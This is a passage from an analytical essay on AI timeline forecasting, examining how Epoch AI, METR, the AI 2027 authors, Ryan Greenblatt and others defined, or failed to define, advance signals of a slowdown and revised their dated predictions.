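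The same analysis comes close to giving a slowdown signal in advance. For dates up to the start of 2027, it gives a range that should contain the next record score 90% of the time. For 31 December 2026, the range is 166.2 to 176.3. A record below 166.2 on that date would be surprising given the current trend, but Epoch AI does not present it as a sign of a slowdown or say it would change any forecast.

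Such a signal could show a slowdown sooner than the time horizon could. If the pace had dropped to the older rate in June 2026, the expected record would have reached the bottom of the range in about five and a half months, when a new record would have had a roughly even chance of falling below the range. One low score would not prove that progress had slowed, but it would give forecasters a reason to investigate further.

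The summer of 2026 shows how easily a lull can be mistaken for a slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September contained nothing higher. By 17 September the bottom of the range had risen to 162.5. But on 16 September, Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI had reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the trend line. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162, compared with 161.1 in the data from two weeks before. Forecasters who use the index should therefore give the date of the data as well as the date of the model.

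The range is also limited because it predicts how good the next record will be, not when it will come. In a complete stall, there would be no new record to compare with it. A better rule would use the best score available on a fixed day, even if no model had been released recently.

In April 2026 Epoch AI also published a formal test for a change of pace, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* It covered four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on the WeirdML coding benchmark. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models progressing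 two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

The method could be used to look for a slowdown, but the researchers set it up to answer the question in their title. Of the eight curves, one rises at a constant rate and five can only keep the same slope or get steeper. Only the remaining two, which allow a break between straight lines, could show slower progress. That choice was reasonable in early 2026, when the evidence suggested acceleration. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its data. It has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of such a curve looks so much like exponential growth that tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. A line with a late break to a shallower slope avoids that problem, and Epoch AI could make it a standard quarterly check.

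Agreement between the three accelerating measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use those checks in training. Progress on other kinds of work could slow without showing up in any of them.

### Uplift and revenue

Uplift is closer to what many forecasts are about, because it measures whether AI makes people or companies faster. In a slowdown, uplift would stay flat while new models kept arriving. Evidence on uplift is scarce, and Costa's 71 findings include only four field experiments. People also change how they use AI as it improves. If programmers start giving it harder jobs, the time saved per job may fall even though they get more done.

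Outsiders can track progress at a single company only through what it releases. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. If a later assessment found a slowdown, readers might be able to check just as little of the evidence.

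Revenue is easier to follow, but it is weaker evidence about capability. A company such as OpenAI could report flat sales because a rival cut prices, even while its own models improved. Sales could also keep growing for years after capability stalled. Slower revenue growth is better evidence about adoption than about capability.

### Computing power and a dated prediction

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, could give the earliest warning of a slowdown, because it would grow more slowly from one generation of models to the next. But a drop in training compute alone could be misleading if a company had moved its chips to research experiments or to running finished models.

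The companies that matter most also tend not to publish their training compute. Costa found no estimate of it for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit (those whose developers keep the model's parameters private), including all those released in 2026. All 35 open systems had an estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems had both, too few to establish how one depends on the other.

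Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, fill that gap with a model. They assume that the time horizon depends on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor *A* for the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute of their own:

growth of *A* over time ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a transition, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Training and experiments are assumed to keep fixed shares of total compute, so slower growth in compute slows progress both directly and by slowing improvements in algorithms.

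From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates. In the model, that is possible only if the two rates are proportional, which gives a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, and a doubling time of four months becomes eight.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by *The Information*. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028, then grows more slowly. AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens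 after the slowdown begins.

To check the theory, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families but levelled off somewhat at the top. They do not think two families are enough to settle the question. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer. The delay for one-week tasks would be seven years, compared with two in the main model.

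The model's weakest assumption is that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments and not by the number or skill of researchers. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A very large workforce of AI researchers would make a bigger difference. The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips, so it is not evidence against forecasters who expect one.

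Its dates are also outdated, because the 2029 baseline uses the old seven-month doubling time. If leading models can already finish a week's work, as Faisal writes, a month's work is only about two more doublings away. At four months per doubling, that would put it in the second half of 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. The slowdown would then delay longer tasks or higher reliability instead.

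The rule can still produce a prediction with a date. Suppose OpenAI's compute growth halves at the start of 2028, after the horizon has been doubling every four months. Under the rule, the doubling time should then rise to about eight months, with some lag while the company trains and releases its next models. Forecasters could probably use METR's data to distinguish a four-month doubling time from an eight-month one sometime in 2029, if the tasks are long enough to measure the models. If the horizon were still doubling every four months by then, forecasters should put less weight on compute as the limit to progress, and those who had pushed their dates back because of the spending figures should bring them forward again.

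## AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

The AI Futures Project is an unusually good test case because it has published dated predictions, graded them and publicly revised its forecasts several times since 2025. Its members have moved their dates both later and earlier, but they have said much less in advance about what would make them change those dates.

### The scenario and its timelines supplement

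*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its main writers, summarised the plot on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In the scenario, AI systems keep getting better at coding, and by early 2026 AI software progresses 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. Early in 2027 the systems come close to fully automating coding. By the end of that year they have improved themselves to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

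While the team was writing the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this explosion of self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied it. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. The post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so the authors expected actual progress to be slower.

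The scenario does well on the first three of the five questions because it gives measures, thresholds and dates. For example, the authors predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted gain.

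Neither AI 2027 nor its timelines supplement appears to state how missing this prediction would change the larger forecast. To make the prediction a registered slowdown signal, the authors would have had to add a rule such as "if the score is below 80%, we will move our median back by six months". The authors grade their own predictions, though they publish a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

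The supplement comes closer to answering the fourth question, about size, because it turns measurements into dates. It estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a chosen length. The other estimates when AI will master a set of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench, then adds time for the gap between such tests and real work. Anyone could enter a longer doubling time and see how much later the predicted arrival would be.

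### A curve that hardly responds to bad news

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the supplement's code published a long critique of it. Much of it concerned a curve to which each forecaster gave about 40% of the probability. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T*₀ months, then

time for *n* doublings = *T*₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

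The authors' central value for *T*₀ was 4.5 months. With that value, the total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, and the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

The starting horizon therefore has little effect on the date. One forecaster on the team thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work. Reaching that from the starting value of 15 minutes takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. If the true starting value were a thousandth of 15 minutes, AI would need twenty doublings, which would take 39 months on the same curve. The forecast date would then be only ten months later, compared with 45 months later if the doubling time were constant.

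Evidence of a longer doubling time would still matter, because at nine months, the top of the authors' 80% range, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45. But the authors had fixed the shrinkage at 10% without allowing for uncertainty, and the critic found their arguments for it weak. The critic also drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's data. Their predictions for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. In the slowest, the horizon levelled off at ten hours, an arbitrary figure that the best models have since passed.

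Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their median significantly, then edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly might. The critique showed that some kinds of unfavorable evidence would hardly change a large part of the forecast, though it did not show that the dates were too early.

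### Signals from an essay and an online discussion

Some of the clearest slowdown signals came from people arguing with the authors. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, objected to the very large speedups in the scenario's model. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

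overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The supplement gave a speedup of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. Even if *s* is infinite, AI would have to accelerate at least 96% of the work to reach the first and at least 99.95% to reach the second.

The authors had already answered part of this objection. They argued that AI could more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments, even if the experiments took as long to run as before. Newman later accepted that he had also misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people at whatever would otherwise slow research, so the objection applies more to how long it takes to build one than to what happens afterwards.

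Newman ended the essay with signs that would count for or against his objections. If AI gives at least a modest speedup to a steadily widening range of research tasks, the obstacles he raised are not holding progress back. If strong speedups stay confined to a narrow set of tasks, or people have to supervise AI as much as before, the model is too optimistic. He also wanted to know whether speedups were spreading to jobs outside AI research.

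These signs are more useful than "if progress stalls", but they would be hard to score because Newman gave no date and no number of tasks. He also knew of no serious attempt to list all the activities that go into making a new model. Forecasters would need such a list to say what share of those activities AI had accelerated.

In an online discussion that spring, a forecaster who appears to have been Kokotajlo proposed a more exact signal. He asked a sceptic to find a disagreement that events would settle before 2027, and suggested checking a year later whether the time horizon on the best available version of METR's test had levelled off or grown at least fourfold. The sceptic accepted, though he was more confident that it would not grow sixteenfold in two years. The forecaster then agreed that his timelines would "lengthen significantly" if coding horizons faltered. The sceptic said that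 if the trend continued, he would become very worried that AGI was near.

This is the closest thing in the early record to a registered slowdown signal. It has a measure, a threshold and a date, and it commits both sides. However, "significantly" is undefined, and the threshold is ambiguous. Fourfold growth in a year means doubling every six months, but the forecaster also described faltering as failing to keep up with METR's trend, which was then a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth of 3.5-fold would have kept up with that trend but missed the fourfold threshold.

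It made no difference in the end. The longest time horizon of any AI model was roughly an hour at the time of the discussion, and within a year METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

A second sceptic in the same discussion said that his view did not depend on the trend. He could easily imagine models beating METR's eight-hour tasks by early 2027 and still being unable to do a software engineer's job for a day, because he expected real-world performance to lag increasingly behind test performance. His forecast could be right even if the horizon grew quickly, so testing it would require another measure, such as how much unsupervised work employers give to models.

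Around the same time, Kokotajlo told another questioner that if the horizon trend was already accelerating, it would be clear by the summer and his timelines would shorten. He gave no threshold for acceleration and did not say what he would conclude if it wasn't clear by then. By conservation of expected evidence, a summer without clear acceleration should have moved his dates later.

### From December 2025 to April 2026

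The table covers the two forecasters with the longest records. The first row is for the superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC) in the next three rows, so it is not exactly comparable with them. The last row is for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What had changed | Trigger named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
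| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, mid-2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | | |
| January 2026 | AC, late 2029 | AC, early 2032 | The model | No |
| April 2026 | AC, mid-2028 | AC, mid-2030 | Data, METR's test version, the required horizon | Partly, in the online discussion |
| August 2026 | AC, November 2027 | AC, January 2030 | Methods and data | No |
| November 2026 | SAR, during 2027 | SAR, during 2027 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | No, but the August model gave it a probability |

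The group's largest move towards later dates came in December 2025, when it replaced its model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because the group now expected smaller speedups from AI before then. The physicist had criticised how the old model handled these speedups, pointing out that the model, when run backwards, contradicted the group's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at the time.

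The horizon's growth had not slowed, so the one slowdown signal that Kokotajlo seems to have accepted played no part in the change. The forecasters' own dates also moved less than the model's. Lifland had distrusted the old model's median of December 2028 and used 2030 instead, so his forecast moved by roughly two years.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that quantitative progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October, but in the scenario companies were worth that much by June.

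The 65% depends on how they averaged. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, and averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for METR's 80% horizon depended even more on which curve they compared it with. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had shown the public, which contained an error. Because 2025 was an ordinary year by the first curve and a slow one by the second, anyone registering a signal would have had to specify in advance which curve to use.

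This kind of grading does provide a rule for changing the forecast. The scenario has coding automation beginning around January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until late 2027. At 40%, it would take more than 52 months, until the second half of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

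Progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as in the scenario, but still faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median of mid-2028 was about 38 months away, which corresponds to roughly 55% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's 2030 median corresponds to less than 40%.

Uplift was the most disputed part of the grading. One critic called it the most important component of the forecast and noted that its pace score was only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. In later replies, they said uplift had risen about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point.

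This is a reasonable defence, but a lower starting point still delays the milestone by the time needed to make up the difference, while a shallower slope would delay it by more and more. The authors also conceded that nobody can observe uplift directly and that their figures are educated guesses, so uplift is a poor measure for a registered signal unless someone else estimates it.

In April 2026 the medians moved earlier again, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo and colleagues listed different kinds of reasons. They added new results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they changed their measure by switching to METR's revised test. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

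Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that makes the date about six months earlier, which is about a third of the total change in his median. Nobody said beforehand that an impressive model would lower the requirement, and nobody has said since that a disappointing one would raise it. If the requirement can only fall, this is again the one-sided updating that conservation of expected evidence forbids.

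Kokotajlo and colleagues give one sign of a slowdown in a footnote to the same update. They had counted some respected company researchers' belief that automated AI research would come soon as weak evidence that it would. They add that if nobody at the AI companies thought they could build an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen. They are right to let researchers' expectations count as evidence either way. But companies racing to build an Automated Coder are so unlikely to be unanimously pessimistic that a forecaster would learn almost nothing by waiting for this sign.

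### Uplift and revenue as new yardsticks

By August 2026, the group had lost some confidence in using the time horizon to forecast dates. Nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of one means no help at all. If *T* is its doubling time,

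months until AC = *T* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Those estimates give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028.

If progress slowed and the doubling time lengthened to ten months, the formula would give early 2030 with the other inputs unchanged. The result also depends on uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The formula gives May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

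The estimated growth rate relies on the same surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company reframe its surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answer options. If the company does so, the next change in reported uplift could result from the new survey design.

The revenue method relates a leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in that score. Revenue is weak evidence about capability, and the forecasters also have to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in.

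Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had supplied the inputs, because each forecaster chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried to do so before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift parameters.

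The August update also raised the scenario's grade to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some of the increase came from new data, but the authors had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the SWE-bench miss. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, though it makes the February and August grades hard to compare.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, said that growth in uplift could slow if AI systems' judgment and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill and start to limit uplift. He did not say how slow that growth would have to become before he moved his dates.

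### METR's estimate and the November revision

The November revision is based mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

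Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so Newman's question about how widely the speedups had spread remains open.

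Outsiders cannot settle these points. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Some of the unredacted evidence comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

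Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times. (One plus 80% of the extra 0.9 is about the same number.) The figure covers overall progress, so it is not directly comparable with the scenario's 1.5, which covers only software. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group.

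Nobody had named this result as a trigger, but the model had produced a probability for it before it happened, which is more than most forecasters can show. Because that probability was only 4%, not seeing the result would have meant little. In August Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Suppose seeing an acceleration of 1.7 would have raised that to 90%. Not seeing it should then have lowered the 50% by less than two points. A useful slowdown signal would have been an acceleration within the model's range that was low enough to be disappointing but likely enough to be worth watching for, and the authors did not specify one.

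Lifland and colleagues revised the forecast by keeping the model's existing settings and discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. The remaining simulations had a median SAR date of February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

The authors could apply the same filter to a disappointing result. If METR's next assessment found an acceleration of 1.3, they could keep only the futures that matched it and publish whatever date resulted. They have not committed to doing so.

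When a forecaster sees a result that was very unlikely under their model, they should also consider that the measurement may be wrong. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for all companies' models and the same 80% share, the AI-driven acceleration would be about 1.3. That is around the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and would be much less reason for a large revision. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

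Anthropic, by contrast, had written down a threshold for acceleration in its safety policy. Progress counts as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

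### What "no substantial deliberate slowdown" excludes

The condition on the November forecast covers only deliberate delays. If a shortage of chips or money, or a technical plateau, kept SAR from arriving in 2027, the forecast would be wrong.

The authors first explicitly adopted this kind of condition in August, when they announced that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documentation had implied that they allowed for non-technical delays, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had left such delays out. For any author who had been allowing for regulation, the April and August dates rest on different assumptions, which may explain part of the move towards earlier dates.

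The word "substantial" still needs a number. Without one, the authors and their critics could reasonably disagree about whether the condition still held if a company spent three months testing a model before using it for research.

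## Other dated forecasts and their response to disappointing results

Other forecasters of fast progress have also had to decide how to respond to disappointing results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said what would signal a slowdown shortly before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and lowered his probabilities afterwards. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published numbers that could have served as signals, but did not say what it would mean if progress fell short of them. Anthropic gave a date for what it calls "powerful AI" and has said very little about what would change that date.

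### Forecasts with a deadline around 2030

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050, which she had revised to about 2040 by 2022. In the model, slower growth in spending or slower improvement in chips or algorithms makes the date later. Readers can therefore calculate how a shortfall would change the forecast, but they still have to decide how large and lasting it must be to count as a slowdown.

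In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible if computing power and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. He acknowledged that developers might run out of training text. He also argued that the pace could not last far beyond 2030, so if AGI had not arrived by then, it might take much longer. The absence of AGI around 2030 would therefore signal a slowdown, but by then the forecast would have been wrong for about three years.

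Todd made a similar argument in March 2025, in an essay on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He expected money, electricity, chips and the supply of researchers to start limiting progress between 2028 and 2032. Either AI would be good enough by then to contribute to AI research, or progress would slow. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, but said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

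Todd also extrapolated test results to the end of 2026. His projections included a six-hour time horizon and a score of at least 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Each has a measure, a threshold and a date, but Todd didn't say how much a miss would change his estimate of AGI by 2030. He said that whether the time horizon would plateau was perhaps the central question of AI forecasting, but he didn't say what would count as a plateau.

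### Larger training runs in late 2024

In late 2024, press reports suggested that larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, were no longer improving models as much as before. Aschenbrenner had come closest to naming such a signal in advance when he warned about training text, but he gave no threshold.

METR's later measurements suggest that progress really was slow between March 2023 and May 2024. The leading time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, a doubling time of more than 16 months. A forecaster who had committed in advance to later dates if the doubling time exceeded seven months would have had to make that change, but METR did not publish the measure until 2025.

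By the time the reports appeared, another kind of training was already working. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers). In December it announced o3 and said the model could solve about 25% of FrontierMath, where earlier models managed about 2%. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's results were far better than people had anticipated, but that its eventual release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story about delays to GPT-5 on the day o3 was announced.

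Several prominent forecasters then predicted earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in the autumn that AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January he was saying three to five. Todd's numbers moved less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the new, faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure about halfway between it and the older one. The faster trend continued, and his figures were too low.

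Pretraining also started to produce gains again. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, notes that Anthropic's Mythos model delivered about six months of progress in three months. He thinks this is most likely because Anthropic trained a much larger model from scratch. The 2024 reports may therefore have been accurate about pretraining at the time, but they were a poor guide to later progress.

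### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's revision

GPT-5 is the best test of the three because Greenblatt had written down what he expected. Since o3's announcement, he had thought companies might scale up reinforcement learning fast enough to produce unusually rapid progress in 2025, especially in programming. A few weeks before GPT-5's release, he posted a median forecast of 2.75 hours for its 50% time horizon, while extrapolating the trend since 2024 gave about 3 hours.

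Greenblatt said that a horizon above 6 hours would mean progress had been fast and would probably stay fast. A result below the trend, he said, would be a strong argument against expecting unusually fast progress in 2025 and 2026. He planned to reassess between two and six weeks after the release. He therefore gave a measure, approximate thresholds in both directions and a date, but not how far his probabilities would move. He added that a disappointing result would be harder to recognise than an impressive one, because METR's test can barely distinguish a 2-hour horizon from a 3-hour one.

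METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. Removing failures unrelated to the model's ability raised it to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly Greenblatt's median. He still revised his forecast substantially, and explained why in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The table also includes his estimate from the following spring, when he changed his mind again.

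| Full automation of AI research and development | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | About 25% | About 15% | About 26% |
| By the start of 2033 | About 50% | 45% | Not stated |

Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 was faster than average, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Some of the 2025 improvement might have been a single jump when o3 came out. But at the start of the year he had thought it quite possible that the horizon would reach 8 hours by August, and it fell far short of that. He moved his forecast later because the year's progress, though faster than average, ruled out the fastest scenarios he had considered.

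He now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, AI would need four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Getting there by the start of 2028 would require the horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave that a chance of about 25%. He thought it would then probably take more than a year to get from month-long test tasks to fully automated research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. There was hardly enough time for all this before 2029.

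The 2033 figure fell by less because the same evidence, another year of steady growth, also made it less likely that progress had begun to level off soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable argument for raising the figure, but that the loss of the fastest scenarios outweighed it.

The ten-point cut also implies how much he should have been prepared to raise his forecast if progress was fast. Suppose he had given an 8-hour horizon by August a 25% chance. By conservation of expected evidence, he should then have raised his forecast for 2029 to 55% if it happened, since 0.25 × 55 + 0.75 × 15 = 25. If he had given it a 40% chance, a rise to 40% would have been enough. He described such fast progress only as "pretty plausible", so nobody can check whether the possible rise and cut balanced.

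One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have been trying to match its competitors with the cheapest model it could rather than build the best one possible. Results over the following months gave this objection some support. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both significantly better than he had expected, and that Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. He put the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months, well below the 170 days he had forecast for the period ahead.

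His biggest mistake was about large software projects whose results are easy to check. He had expected AI's 50% horizon on such projects to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks. By March 2026 he thought the true factor was around 20, and possibly more than 100. AI systems could write their own tests and keep correcting their work, which let them finish some projects that would take a person months or years. GPT-5's time horizon had not shown this, so the original cut was a reasonable response to what he knew in August. Treating 170 days as the likely pace was less reasonable, because the average for the year so far was 135.

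Many other people lengthened their forecasts that autumn. Wiblin says that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing capabilities trend but that the public saw it as a flop. Early in 2026 he published a video explaining why timelines had been getting longer, which he now calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever released. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved both dates about a year earlier.

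In January, Wiblin suggested that more than half of the progress in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make AI more expensive than people. A Redwood Research analysis then found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a person's as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin partly withdrew the argument, but noted that this was one analysis of one test.

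Wiblin also named some future events that would change his mind. The company Andon Labs lets AI systems run shops and cafés, which have so far lost money. If the AI systems began to compete with human managers, he would update strongly towards AGI arriving soon. He treats AI's continuing trouble with messy work as a reason to expect AGI later, but he sets no deadline by which the shops should be profitable.

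### METR's trials with developers

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Newman, the critic of *AI 2027*, had asked a few months earlier for evidence on how widely AI was speeding up work, without giving a number or a date. Greenblatt's GPT-5 update, published soon after the trial, did not list it among the reasons for his lower probabilities. Leaving it out was partly justified, because one trial measures how useful AI is at a given moment, not how fast it is improving. But the trial should still have counted against any forecast that assumed AI was already speeding up skilled programmers.

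METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time taken when using AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

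The returning developers went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster, but both new intervals include no effect. METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It believes the true benefit is probably larger than it measured.

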